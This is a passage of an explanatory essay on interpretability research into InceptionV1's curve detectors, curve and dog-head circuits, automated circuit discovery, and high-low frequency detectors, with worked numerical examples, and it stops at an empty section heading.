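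None of the seven arguments is specific to curves, and Olah and colleagues offered them as a general toolkit for testing what a neuron detects. They acknowledged that even together the arguments don't rule out a rare second stimulus that also makes the neurons fire. But they thought the evidence established that curves make these neurons fire, that each neuron responds to curves at a different orientation, and that any other stimulus must be rare or have a weak effect. They also thought the arguments met the standards of evidence in neuroscience, as they understood them.

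### Telling a curve from a clock

Feature visualization produced a curve every time the group applied it to these neurons, even in the variant that generates several images and pushes them to differ. The neurons are therefore unlikely to respond as strongly to anything else. The method provides less evidence about weak responses, and it has general problems that affect the whole thread.

With photographs, it is harder to tell what caused the response. Many of the images that excite neuron 3b:379 most are clocks, and a single activation for a whole patch doesn't show which part of the clock mattered. *Curve Detectors* uses attribution, a way of dividing a response among its inputs. For a given image, it multiplies the activation of each mixed3a neuron by its weight to 3b:379, which gives the amount that the earlier neuron added or took away. It then runs feature visualization on these products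 together. The resulting picture combines the earlier features that influenced 3b:379 in that image, and it shows curves.

*Curve Detectors* treats this division as exact because a neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the previous layer. But the curve detectors come after one of InceptionV1's bottlenecks, so the multiplied-out weights leave out a ReLU. The pictures also used the absolute values of the products, so a curve could appear in a picture because it made the neuron fire less. The method is good for ruling out the hands and numerals of a clock, but less reliable for measuring how much each part of the image contributed.

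### Eight hundred images sorted by hand

3b:379 fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly. Above zero, its activations follow an exponential distribution, so responses become rarer by the same factor with each equal increase in strength. *Curve Detectors* names Brice Menard as the first person known to have noticed that many neurons behave this way.

*Curve Detectors* sorts randomly chosen images by how strongly they activate a curve neuron. The strongest responses come from curves like the one in the neuron's feature visualization. Weak responses come from curves that are too flat, tilted, or otherwise imperfect. Images with activations near zero mostly contain straight lines or no arcs, though some contain curves about 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. The most negative pre-activations come from curves tilted even further.

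*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a similar two-sided pattern in macaque monkeys. Some neurons in V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex, are excited by one arrangement of contours and consistently suppressed by another. In InceptionV1, however, the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so 3b:379 outputs zero both for an opposing curve and for most images with no curve.

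Nick Cammarata, one of the authors, then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The sample took a fixed number of images from each band of activation 100 units wide, so it included many strong responses that a random sample would almost never contain. He used four classes:

- a curve at roughly the neuron's orientation, running across most of the image's width
- an imperfect curve, similar but with at least one significant defect, such as a corner that interrupts the arc
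- an unrelated image, with no curve
- an opposing curve, more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation.

The classes separated cleanly by activation, but Cammarata had labeled many of the images that activated the neuron as neither curves nor imperfect curves. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was in the photograph. When he and his coauthors made attribution pictures for the doubtful images, many of them showed subtle curves. They concluded that in these cases 3b:379 seemed to be "a superhuman curve detector".

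That conclusion relies on attributions computed from the network itself. Much of the input to 3b:379 comes from cruder curve detectors in mixed3a, so an attribution picture is likely to contain curves whenever those neurons fire, even if the image has no curve. It would have been better to have a second person label the doubtful images without seeing the attributions.

More labellers needn't have cost much. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a study in which online workers rated images for individual neurons, treats the number of raters per image as a choice to weigh against cost. Each rating of an image cost $0.004. At that price, five people could rate each of 800 images for $16, though Cammarata's four classes might take longer to judge and cost more.

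### Counting images or adding up activations

Equal samples from each band show how the labels change with activation, but not how often each case occurs. To estimate that, *Curve Detectors* applies the proportions of the four classes in each band to the natural distribution of activations over ImageNet. The strong responses disappear from the resulting plot because they are many orders of magnitude rarer than the weak ones. Most of the images labelled as curves also seem to fall where the neuron fires weakly or not at all, which the paper calls perhaps more concerning.

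The authors proposed a different measure, contribution to expected value. The expected value is the neuron's average activation. To find how much of it comes from one class of images, add up the activations for that class and divide by the total for all images. The following numbers are invented, and describe 1,000 image patches:

| Activation of each patch | Patches | Patches with a curve | Total activation | Activation from curves |
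|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 32 | 3,000 | 2,100 |

Patches with curves account for 70% of this imaginary neuron's total activation (2,100 of 3,000 units), because its ten strong responses, all to curves, add up to twice as much as its hundred weak ones. Counting patches instead makes it look like a poor curve detector. Only 20 of the 110 patches it fires for (18%) contain a curve, and it is silent or barely active for 22 of the 32 patches with a curve.

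Adding up activations makes sense because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so a response of 200 has twenty times the effect of a response of 10, and a response of zero has no effect. "Curve Detectors" suggests that the sum might even understate the importance of strong responses, since max pooling passes on only the largest value in a neighbourhood.

For the real 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the expected value. "Curve Detectors" considers this consistent with a real curve detector, and suggests that the rest came from labelling errors and from noisy images that made the neuron misfire. It doesn't measure how much each contributed, so its explanation for the other 45% is a plausible guess.

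The measure also ignores every curve that the neuron misses, because a silent neuron contributes zero. If the top row of the table had 500 curves instead of 12, the share would still be 70%. Misses are usually reported with a precision-recall curve, which shows what fraction of the firings are correct and what fraction of the real cases the detector finds. *Curve Detectors* leaves it out because labelling errors might dominate the result. The concern is reasonable. In the invented example, if a labeller wrongly saw a curve in one of every hundred silent patches without one, that would add about nine false misses, almost as many as there are strong responses. Strong responses are far rarer in the real data, so the distortion would be worse. Still, this experiment doesn't show what fraction of curves 3b:379 detects.

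### Drawn curves and drawn angles

Photographs don't come labelled with the radius or orientation of the curves in them, so the group drew its own stimuli, as visual neuroscientists often do. Pasupathy and Connor (2001), for example, tested cells in V4 with 366 closed shapes built from convex and concave pieces of boundary. Every cell responded to a wide variety of shapes, and none seemed to encode a single whole shape. But most cells responded best to a particular kind of boundary in a particular place, such as a concave curve on the right. Someone who looked only at the range of shapes that excited such a cell could easily have missed this preference.

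*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, by Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, reported similar tuning in a network trained for image classification. The three were neuroscientists working outside the thread, so it is less likely that the Distill group saw shape detectors only because it was looking for them. Their result doesn't show that any one neuron in InceptionV1 is a pure curve detector.

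The Distill experiments varied a drawn curve's orientation and curvature together and plotted each neuron's response as a heat map. The best drawings excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average over the dataset, where a standard deviation measures how widely a neuron's activations normally vary. These drawings contained only a simple curve, with no clock hands, wheel spokes or fur, so they are also good evidence that the curve itself causes the response.

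On the heat maps, the region of strong response is roughly a triangle. A neuron responds to tight curves over a wide range of orientations and to flat ones over a narrow range, because a tight curve contains many directions, and a full circle all of them, while the direction of a nearly straight line hardly changes. "Curve Detectors" also varied colour and used both filled and unfilled shapes, which confirmed that the neurons' responses don't depend on cosmetic properties, as the photographs had suggested.

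The neurons tolerate such a wide range of radii that they respond partially even to straight edges, which can be seen as curves of infinite radius. They might therefore respond to almost any shape with the right orientation. The authors couldn't draw every possible shape, so they tested angles, meaning two straight lines that meet at a corner. A neuron responded somewhat when one side of the angle ran along the tangent of its preferred curve. On the heat map, this gave two separate lines of activity, one for each side. The response was strongest where these lines met, because there the whole angle was most like the preferred curve. The authors then rounded off the corner in steps. With each step, the strongest response increased and the space between the two lines filled in further, until the activity formed the triangle from the curve experiment.

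These results make it hard to argue that the neurons only detect edges. *Curve Detectors* also uses the results to defend purity, arguing that weak responses to edges and angles are a natural extension of how the network detects curves. That is reasonable, but it makes purity partly a matter of definition. An angle counts as a poor curve rather than a second kind of stimulus, so a response to an angle could not have counted against the claim.

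The heat maps also showed thin wisps running through the triangles, where barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature changed the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve Detectors" calls the neurons "fragile and non-robust" and reports the same problem in other families, as early as the Gabor family in conv2d1. The problem appeared when only two properties were varied, so the paper predicts that someone free to change any pixel could find worse failures.

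They offered no defence on this point, but suggested that early neurons would be a good place to study adversarial attacks (small, deliberate changes to an image that cause errors), because one can trace the whole circuit back to the input. The neurons respond to a broad class of curves, but they may not respond equally to two curves that look the same to a person.

### Ten neurons around a circle

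Hand labelling took so much work that the researchers did it only for 3b:379. They expected the other nine neurons to behave the same way, and the joint tuning curve gave some support for this. When they rotated photographs that excite a curve detector, the activations of the ten neurons peaked one after another around the full circle. That would be unlikely if each neuron detected something different that merely looked like a curve in its feature visualization.

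For drawn curves, the group introduced a more compact plot, the radial tuning curve. It wraps the orientations around a circle, and the distance from the centre shows how strongly a neuron responds to a curve at that angle. Readers can use it to compare whole families of neurons from different layers.

InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four successive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. One group in conv2d2 responds to several nested curves with the same orientation and increasing radii. Another, the combed edges, responds to a line with several smaller lines sticking out of it. Both groups also respond weakly to curves 180 degrees from their main orientation. These extra responses, called echoes, still occur in the curve detectors in mixed3a but not in those in mixed3b.

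The radial plot for mixed3b also has gaps, two large ones at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. This is a problem for the claim that the family of ten neurons spans all orientations. *Curve Detectors* explains the gaps partly by noting that other neurons in the layer, called double curve detectors, respond to curves at two different orientations and help to fill them. But a neuron that prefers two separate orientations doesn't fit well in a family that is supposed to be pure. The ten don't include the double curve detectors, so the tests of purity left out the curve neurons most likely to fail them. Gorton later repeated the tests with drawn curves in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* and found curve features in several of the gaps, spread over more than one neuron.

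### Combing

Feature visualizations of curve detectors often show small lines perpendicular to the curve on both sides, like the teeth of a comb. These lines excite the neurons slightly, an effect the group called combing. Combing occurs in many models, including ones trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet. It also occurs in detectors of lines and of other shapes made from lines.

It may occur in animals too. A team applied a process similar to feature visualization to a neuron in a macaque's V4 and found that one of the images that excited it most was a circular shape with lines sticking outwards. *Curve Detectors* calls this weak evidence. The evidence comes from a single neuron, and a round shape with spikes could excite that neuron for reasons unrelated to those in InceptionV1.

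*Curve Detectors* offers several explanations for combing without favouring any of them. One is that curves in photographs often have lines perpendicular to them, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Another is that combing might help later neurons detect fur. Perpendicular lines might also provide contrast, since a curve detector responds most when the orientation changes sharply between the curve and its surroundings.

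The last explanation is that combing is a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit. A curve detector has to distinguish one strong curve from a texture of many parallel lines, so parallel lines beside the curve should reduce its response, but only up to a limit. In conv2d1, lines at right angles to an edge detector's orientation inhibit it. Suppose that edge detectors perpendicular to the curve add 3 to a curve detector's response. A texture parallel to the curve will silence them, which removes that 3 but no more. A direct negative weight from detectors of parallel lines would instead subtract more as the texture grew stronger. The indirect route caps the inhibition without extra neurons but, as a side effect, perpendicular lines excite the curve detector a little. Researchers could test this explanation by editing the weights, but "Curve Detectors" leaves combing as an open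 question.

The researchers also ran into combing when they used the curve detectors' attribution pictures to trace curves in photographs. The tracing separated lines and curves clearly, with fewer visual artifacts, but unwanted perpendicular lines grew from the edges. In another prototype, a program adjusted the equations of smooth curves called splines until they fitted an image. The researchers combined it with groups of neurons that respond to butterflies, which they found by applying NMF to many butterfly pictures, and so could fit splines to butterflies automatically. They didn't compare either tool in detail with existing methods, and thought that classical algorithms designed for tracing would probably do better. The prototypes do show that the curve detectors' responses contain enough information to locate curves in ordinary photographs.

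### A curve or the rim of a cup

The Circuits researchers expected to spend about a week on the curve family but spent months. At that rate, nobody would finish studying 10,000 neurons. The researchers replied that they had understood the basics at first glance, and that feature visualization and dataset examples together are usually strong evidence of what a neuron does. The longer study confirmed their first impression of these ten neurons. But they had chosen curves partly because curves are easy to test, and a quick look may be less reliable for neurons that are harder to describe.

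Responses to drawn curves suggest that neuron 4a:406, one layer after the main family, detects upward-facing curves, but it also responds to curves at two other angles. Dataset examples explain these additional responses, because the images that excite the neuron show the tops of cups and pans from an angle. *Curve Detectors* suggests thinking of it instead as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. Here a quick look at photographs was more informative than careful measurements with drawings, because the drawings varied the wrong property.

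Whether to call 4a:406 a curve detector is still a matter of judgement, and the Circuits thread uses it as an example of how subjective interpretability can be. In most of the network, separate neurons respond to abstract shapes and everyday objects, but the thread suggests that mixed4a is where shapes give way to objects. An experimenter could compare the neuron's responses to cups and to bare tilted rings. If it responded to both, "curve", "tilted circle" and "cup rim" would all predict some of its behaviour, and the choice of label would depend on the images for which one wanted to predict its response.

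## Can an algorithm be read from the network's weights?

Photographs and drawings can show what the curve detectors respond to, but not how the network computes the response. That requires looking at the weights. Olah and colleagues expected the connections between neurons to be messy, but found orderly patterns from which they thought they could read algorithms. However, anyone who searches thousands of numbers for patterns is likely to find some. In his 2020 talk, Olah asked how the group could know it wasn't fooling itself, and suggested two checks, which were to edit a circuit and see whether the network's behaviour changed as expected, and to rebuild a circuit by hand. The group rebuilt the curve circuit and promised an editing test for a circuit that recognizes dogs' heads.

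### From edges to curves

The curve circuit spans the network's first five layers. Gabor filters, which detect edges, feed rough line detectors. These feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, which feed the ten curve detectors of mixed3b.

At each step, a detector has positive weights from earlier detectors positioned along its shape and oriented to match the shape's direction at that point. For example, a detector of arches (curves that bulge upwards) is excited by horizontal lines at the top, upward-sloping lines on the left and downward-sloping lines on the right. This works because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight.

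Two families of neurons in conv2d2 also contribute to later curve detectors. *Curve Detectors* suggests that the nested-curve family helps these detectors respond to curves with a wide range of radii. The combed-edge family plays a part in combing.

Olah and colleagues looked most closely at the last step, from the early curve detectors in mixed3a to the curve detectors in mixed3b. A 5×5 grid of expanded weights connects each early detector to each later one. If both neurons respond most to the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. If they respond most to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

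The following grid has invented weights. It connects an early detector of small arches to a later detector of a larger arch.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Row 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive weights add up to 11. An early detector of cups (curves that bulge downwards) connects to the same later neuron. Its weights are −2, −2, −3, −2 and −2 at the five positions where the arch weights are positive, and zero elsewhere. The later neuron has a bias of −2.

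| Image | Input from the arch detector | Input from the cup detector | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arch along the positive weights | Fires at 1 in five positions: 11 | Silent: 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Small arches all over the patch | Fires at 1 in all 25 positions: 3 | Silent: 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A cup that touches the top of the arch, in columns 2 to 4 of row 2 | Fires at 0.4 along the cup: 2.8 | Fires at 1 along the cup: −7 | −6.2 | 0 |
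| A straight line along row 2 | Fires at 0.5 along the line: 3.5 | Fires at 0.5 along the line: −3.5 | −2 | 0 |

The small negative weights around the arch keep the response to a repeating texture low. The negative weights from the cup detector do the same for the cup and the straight line, which would otherwise produce activations of 0.8 and 1.5.

The arch detector's weak response in the third image is an echo, like those the real detectors produce in mixed3a. Inhibition from opposing detectors could be enough to explain why the echoes are gone by mixed3b.

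The weights also vary when two detectors differ slightly in orientation. An early detector tilted a little clockwise matches the right side of the arch better than the left, and Olah and colleagues often found larger positive weights on the side that matched better.

The curve circuit has around 50,000 parameters, too many to explain one at a time. But the same few patterns recur at different angles, and this symmetry reduces the amount to explain to the equivalent of roughly a thousand parameters. A short rule can generate most of those if the description is right.

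### A copy written by hand

The group tested its description by writing such rules. Olah's talk describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of a new network without any training. The network had hundreds of neurons over five layers, leading up to curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* calls this network an "artificial artificial neural network" because it is a handmade imitation of an artificial one.

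"Curve Circuits" compared how the handmade and natural detectors responded to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations. The handmade neurons approximated the natural ones, so the method the paper describes is enough to detect such curves and to produce roughly the same pattern of strong and weak responses.

Olah called the copy a clean-room reimplementation. In software, this normally means that one team describes what a program does and another, which has never seen its code, writes a new version. The separation was looser here because, although Olah set the copy's weights without looking at the originals, he had been studying how the network's weights implement its neurons since 2018 and had worked out how edges and lines build up to curves. He may have relied on details he never wrote down, so the copy is better evidence of what he understood than of whether someone else could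 make it from the published description.

The copy also performed worse than the original when colours and textures varied, although it reproduced the geometry of the algorithm. Handling that variation is a large part of what makes detecting curves in photographs difficult. Cammarata had found that in InceptionV1, successive layers of shape detectors take input from increasingly sophisticated texture and colour neurons.

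The comparison also doesn't show what the long tail of small weights does, and these weights can add up. Suppose 100 of a neuron's 6,400 expanded weights are 1 and the other 6,300 are 0.01. If every input has an activation of 1, the large weights contribute 100 and the small ones 63. In a real neuron, positive and negative weights would partly cancel, and many inputs would be inactive.

A plain drawing of a curve contains no fur, foliage or shadows, so it probably activates fewer early neurons than a photograph does. This makes it a relatively easy test for a copy that leaves out the small weights. The copy's success suggests that the detectors don't need these weights to respond to clean curves, but the weights may still matter for photographs, or for other things the detectors contribute to the network.

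Removing connections from the original network would test this more directly. *Curve Detectors* reports using circuit editing to ablate, or switch off, parts of neurons' behaviour, and suggests that editing might also remove the unwanted perpendicular lines from its curve-tracing tool. It gives no measurements for either use.

### Dog heads facing left and right

The dog-head circuit is deeper in the network and spans four layers. In three of them, one pathway detects heads facing left and a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step. Neurons in the final layer take input from both and respond to a head facing either way.

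Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning over cases" and were surprised that training had produced it. The circuit keeps track of where the parts are, although it would be easier to recognize heads from both sides by looking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Its detectors for a head with a neck, for example, respond only if the head is on the correct side.

The final neurons also respond to left-facing and right-facing heads in different regions, which extend from the centre in different directions. This lets the snouts meet at the same point whichever way the animal faces.

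A simplified calculation shows why the inhibition matters. Let L be the evidence for a left-facing head at some position and R the evidence for a right-facing one. One pathway computes ReLU(L − R), the other computes ReLU(R − L), and a final neuron adds the results.

| Evidence | Final neuron | A detector that adds L and R |
|---|---|---|
| L = 3, R = 0 | 3 | 3 |
| L = 0, R = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| L = 3, R = 3 | 0 | 6 |

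A jumble of parts from both views excites the simple detector most but leaves the final neuron inactive. Olah and colleagues compared this to XOR (exclusive or), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In the real network the effect is weaker, because parts of heads also influence the final detectors through more direct routes. The table also assumes that both kinds of evidence occur at the same position, so evidence from two dogs standing side by side needn't cancel out.

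Olah and colleagues promised a later article analysing the circuit in depth and testing their account by editing the weights. None of the other eight articles in the thread did so. Olah reported in his talk that removing the right-facing detector made the network misclassify animals facing right, but only in a single line without figures.

Judging how specific the effect was would require the error rates for animals facing each way and the results of removing a comparable neuron from elsewhere in the layer. The dog-head circuit therefore has less published support than the curve circuit, though its algorithm is more interesting.

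Olah and colleagues expected some patterns, such as unioning over cases, equivariance and superposition, to recur in many circuits. They called these patterns motifs, a term from systems biology for small arrangements of connections that appear in many networks of genes or neurons. They thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, because understanding a motif would help wherever it occurred. But they first wanted a foundation of well-understood circuits.

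### Finding circuits automatically

All these circuits depended on people choosing which connections to examine. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, questioned that choice. Their example was the thread's diagram of a car detector, which shows connections from window, wheel and car-body detectors but leaves out the neuron's other inputs. They asked what justified the selection, how much of the neuron's behaviour the selected connections preserved, and how the network built the wheel and window detectors.

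The method removes connections from a trained network while trying to preserve one neuron's activations. It works on kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another. Each kernel either keeps its original weights or is set to zero. The network is not retrained afterward, because retraining could create a new circuit. Whatever remains was therefore already in the network.

There are too many combinations of kernels to try them all, so the method scores each kernel separately. Hamblin and colleagues preferred a score that multiplies the kernel's output at each position by the gradient, which measures how much the target neuron would change if that output changed slightly, and then averages the absolute values of these products. If a kernel has an output of 2 at some position and the gradient there is 0.5, that position contributes 1 to the average. Even a kernel with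 large weights scores zero if its output has no effect on the target.

Hamblin and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, all trained on ImageNet, and a version of AlexNet trained to use fewer connections. In each network they chose 60 neurons at random and used 2,000 images to compare each neuron's activations before and after pruning. Choosing kernels by any of three gradient-based scores worked about equally well, and better than choosing the kernels with the largest weights.

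That result matters for the thread's usual practice of starting with the largest weights, because a large weight is a poor guide if the earlier neuron rarely fires or if the connection lies on a path that hardly affects the target. The comparison isn't quite fair to someone tracing a circuit by hand, though, who starts at the target neuron and follows connections backwards. The pruning test ranked kernels by size across all the preceding layers, including many that a person would never have reached.

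Some neurons needed very few connections. One in AlexNet's third convolutional layer had 12,864 kernels leading to it, and Hamblin and colleagues pruned these to 13 while keeping its activations highly correlated with the originals. They could then draw the whole circuit, from the pixels to the neuron, in one diagram. The circuit seemed mainly to check for a magenta dot to the right of the centre, although the neuron's feature visualization had suggested something far more complex. This was one of the easier examples, as other neurons lost their original behaviour quickly as the pruning continued.

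The same method can search for the connections behind a neuron's response to particular images. Hamblin and colleagues applied it to a polysemantic neuron in the sparser AlexNet that responded to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They extracted one circuit that preserved the response to terriers but not to cylinders, and another that did the reverse. The two circuits used much the same kernels in the first layer but diverged in later layers. As a control, they mixed the terrier and cylinder images, split them into two random halves, and extracted a circuit for each half. These circuits were nearly identical, which suggests that the first two differed because of the subjects of the images and not because of the pruning.

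For a circle detector in AlexNet, circuits pruned to preserve the response to arcs at two different angles shared less than a tenth of their kernels, but each circuit worked for arcs of different sizes. This fits the thread's view that networks build round shapes from curves in separate orientations. Right-angled corners inhibited the detector, and the circuits for different corner angles were also largely separate. The detector therefore seems to have connections that help it tell a circle from a square.

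A pruned circuit can have a high correlation across 2,000 images and still fail on a few unusual ones. It also has to be simple enough for a person to understand, which is more likely with 13 kernels than with several thousand. For neurons in the first category, the method replaces much of the manual search and measures what the simplification loses.

Later researchers often started from a visual concept instead of a single neuron. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues' *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) traces connectivity to find the computations specific to a concept. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) applies a related approach to vision transformers to find a set of connections sufficient for a task such as recognizing one class. It uses activation patching, replacing an image's activations with those from a version with the object removed, to see which connections affect the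 result.

A circuit found this way shows which components are enough to preserve a classification, but researchers still have to work out what each one detects and how they combine. Individual neurons may also be the wrong units to study. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found features spread over several neurons, and a list of individual neurons would not separate those features.

Even the list can depend heavily on the images researchers choose. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) reported that adding, removing or replacing a few examples of the same concept can change the resulting circuit unpredictably. Their remedy is to run any existing discovery method many times, randomly deleting some or most of the images each time. They keep a component if it appears in nearly all the runs, exclude it if it appears in almost none, and otherwise make no decision.

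Let p be the probability of deleting each image, and let τ be the share of runs that must agree. This procedure is mathematically guaranteed to tolerate up to r changes to the image collection, where r is the largest whole number for which pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. All r changed images drop out of a run with probability pʳ, and the changes can't affect those runs, so a component's share of the runs can fall by at most 1 − pʳ.

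Suppose p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95. Then 0.9⁵ is about 0.59, above the required 0.55, but 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, below it. The guarantee therefore covers five changes: a component that appeared in more than 95% of runs would still appear in a majority after them. However, with p at 0.9, each run sees only about a tenth of the images. If p were 0.5, the guarantee wouldn't cover even one change. The researchers also estimate these shares from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

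Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on two residual networks and a vision transformer. On images that differed from those used to find the circuits, its circuits were up to 56% more accurate than those found by ordinary methods, and they used up to 41% fewer neurons. In a circuit for African crocodiles, the procedure kept a neuron for teeth and left out one for birds, whose inclusion had depended on which photographs were used. The procedure would help less with a misleading cue that appeared in every photograph. If all the crocodiles were in water, a neuron for water could pass the stability test as easily as one for teeth.

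## What are high-low frequency detectors, and do other networks and animals have them?

High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond to fine texture on one side of their patch of the image and smooth texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen of them in mixed3a, which nobody in the group had expected. They address a worry left by the work on curves, that researchers might only be able to understand features they already have in mind. Curves were a fairly easy test of the thread's methods because anyone could have guessed that a vision network would detect them, and neuroscientists already knew of cells that prefer curved boundaries.

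"Frequency" here means spatial frequency, which is how often light and dark alternate over a given distance. Gravel has a high spatial frequency, and a clear sky has a low one. Olah and colleagues wrote that these neurons confused them at first but seemed "simple and elegant" in retrospect.

### Three tests of what the neurons detect

The researchers began with feature visualization. The optimized images for all the neurons showed the same contrast between a finely patterned side and a smooth side, each at its own angle. For neuron 3a:136, the researchers also used a variant that optimizes several images to differ from one another. Various patterns appeared along the border between the two sides, but every image kept the contrast. The researchers thought these extra patterns probably lay outside the part of the image that affects the neuron.

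Next, they collected the crops from ImageNet that activated 3a:136 most. Many showed a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others had no blurred background, such as the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The article distinguishes these neurons from boundary detectors because a change of texture can excite them where no object ends.

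The third test used drawn stimuli, each with a fine pattern on one half and a coarse pattern on the other. The authors plotted each neuron's response as they rotated the stimulus and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, because they didn't know in advance how large the difference had to be. Each neuron responded only over a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. This family needs all 360 degrees because turning the stimulus by 180 degrees swaps the fine and coarse sides.

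The drawings contained no feathers or microphones, so they are good evidence that the contrast itself makes the neurons fire. They are weaker evidence that nothing else does, because the researchers designed them around the property they already suspected. The photographs don't rule out other triggers either, because the article shows only those that produced the strongest responses. It includes no sample like the one Cammarata sorted by hand for a curve detector, which also covered weak responses.

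### Two ways to build one

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* considers two designs that could give these neurons their orientation. In the first ("Equivariant→Equivariant"), the previous layer already has neurons that detect a change from fine to smooth texture at a particular angle. The later neuron refines their output or, in the extreme case, just passes it on. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors this way, from cruder curve detectors. In the second ("Invariant→Equivariant"), the earlier neurons respond to fine or smooth texture at any angle, and the orientation comes entirely from the spatial arrangement of the later neuron's weights for each texture.

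The two designs would produce different weights. An input that already detects the right kind of border is useful anywhere along that border, so its weights should form a solid positive stripe through the middle of the grid. A plain detector of fine texture is useful on one side of the border and misleading on the other, so its weights should switch from positive to negative across it.

The strongest weights from conv2d2 to neuron 3a:110 mostly fit the second design. One group of earlier neurons excites 3a:110 on the left and inhibits it on the right, while another group does the reverse. The authors were surprised to find the same two groups feeding into all the other high-low frequency detectors, with the weights arranged at other angles. One group seemed to respond to fine textures in general, and the other to smooth ones.

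An example with invented weights shows why this arrangement works. The detector responds to fine texture on the left. Its fine-texture inputs have a weight of 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and its smooth-texture inputs have the opposite weights. Each input fires at 1 wherever its texture is present.

| Image | From fine-texture inputs | From smooth-texture inputs | Pre-activation | Activation |
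|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, smooth on the right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Smooth on the left, fine on the right | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Fine on both sides | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth on both sides | 0 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Texture that is uniformly fine or uniformly smooth cancels out. Rotating the weights a quarter turn clockwise produces a detector for fine texture above smooth texture, using the same inputs.

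To check that the two groups were real, the authors applied non-negative matrix factorization to the connections. This produced two mixtures of neurons, an HF-factor whose feature visualization looked like generic fine texture and an LF-factor whose visualization looked smooth. Both factors draw on several neurons, with the five largest contributions ranging from 0.93 to 0.55 in the HF-factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the LF-factor. Their spatial patterns are nearly mirror images, since one excites the detector where the other inhibits it. The authors found a similar pair when they traced the connections one layer further back, to conv2d1.

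A two-part factorization always returns two parts, whatever the weights. The HF-factor might also have detected one particular fine pattern, such as mesh, rather than high frequencies in general. The authors therefore tested the factors with drawings of a single texture, varying its frequency and angle. The angle had little effect on either factor. The HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones, as the second design requires.

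One of InceptionV1's bottlenecks lies between conv2d2 and mixed3a, and it squeezes many channels into a few, much as the factorization does. This may partly explain why the two factors came out more clearly than they might in another network, but similar factors also appeared in networks without the bottleneck.

The analysis also relies on the linear approximation, so it shows whether each input raises or lowers the detector's activation more reliably than it shows how strongly the detector will respond. The inputs may explain the colours in the feature visualizations. The fine side always appeared in green and magenta, and the HF-factor responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, so the neurons may have inherited a slight colour preference that has nothing to do with detecting a change of frequency.

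One input, neuron 181 of conv2d2, looked as if it might belong to the first design, because it detects a contrast between textures and already has some spatial structure. If 3a:70 used that structure, the weights between them should have formed the solid positive stripe. Instead, 181 contributed in the same pattern as the fine-texture inputs, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. The article tentatively suggests that 181 simply responds more strongly to high frequencies. This is a useful check, because the weights could have contradicted the article's account of how the family works. But it covers only one connection, and the article reports no experiment that removed the fine-texture inputs or set the weights of a copy by hand.

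### Evidence that an object has ended

The next layer, mixed3b, uses the high-low frequency detectors mainly to find boundaries between objects. "High-Low Frequency Detectors" ranks mixed3b's neurons by the overall size of their weights from the whole family, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Eight of the top twenty take part in some kind of boundary detection. Because squaring removes the sign, the ranking counts strong inhibition as well as strong excitation.

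Neuron 3b:345, for example, detects vertical boundaries. It takes input from high-low frequency detectors, edge detectors, colour-contrast detectors and neurons that respond to the ends of lines. A change of texture is an especially helpful clue in photographs, where the subject is often in focus and the background isn't.

Like many neurons in mixed3b, 3b:345 responds in much the same way whichever side has the fine texture. It has strong positive weights from detectors for fine texture on the left and on the right, all arranged along a vertical line. This makes sense for a boundary detector, because an object can be on either side of its edge. The detectors for the two directions have very similar weights to each boundary neuron examined.

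High-low frequency detectors also inhibit some of the neurons they connect to, through negative weights. They inhibit the double boundary detector 3b:314 in places where an object should continue without a break, because a change of texture there is evidence against the shape that 3b:314 responds to.

The remaining neurons in the top twenty have other functions. High-low frequency detectors also contribute to detectors of bumps, divots, lines and curves, to an hourglass detector (3b:365), and to at least one center-surround neuron. They help detect more complex shapes in mixed4a and beyond. Calling them "part of the boundary detector" would therefore describe their role too narrowly, though these other uses don't undermine the description of what they respond to.

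### The same family in other networks

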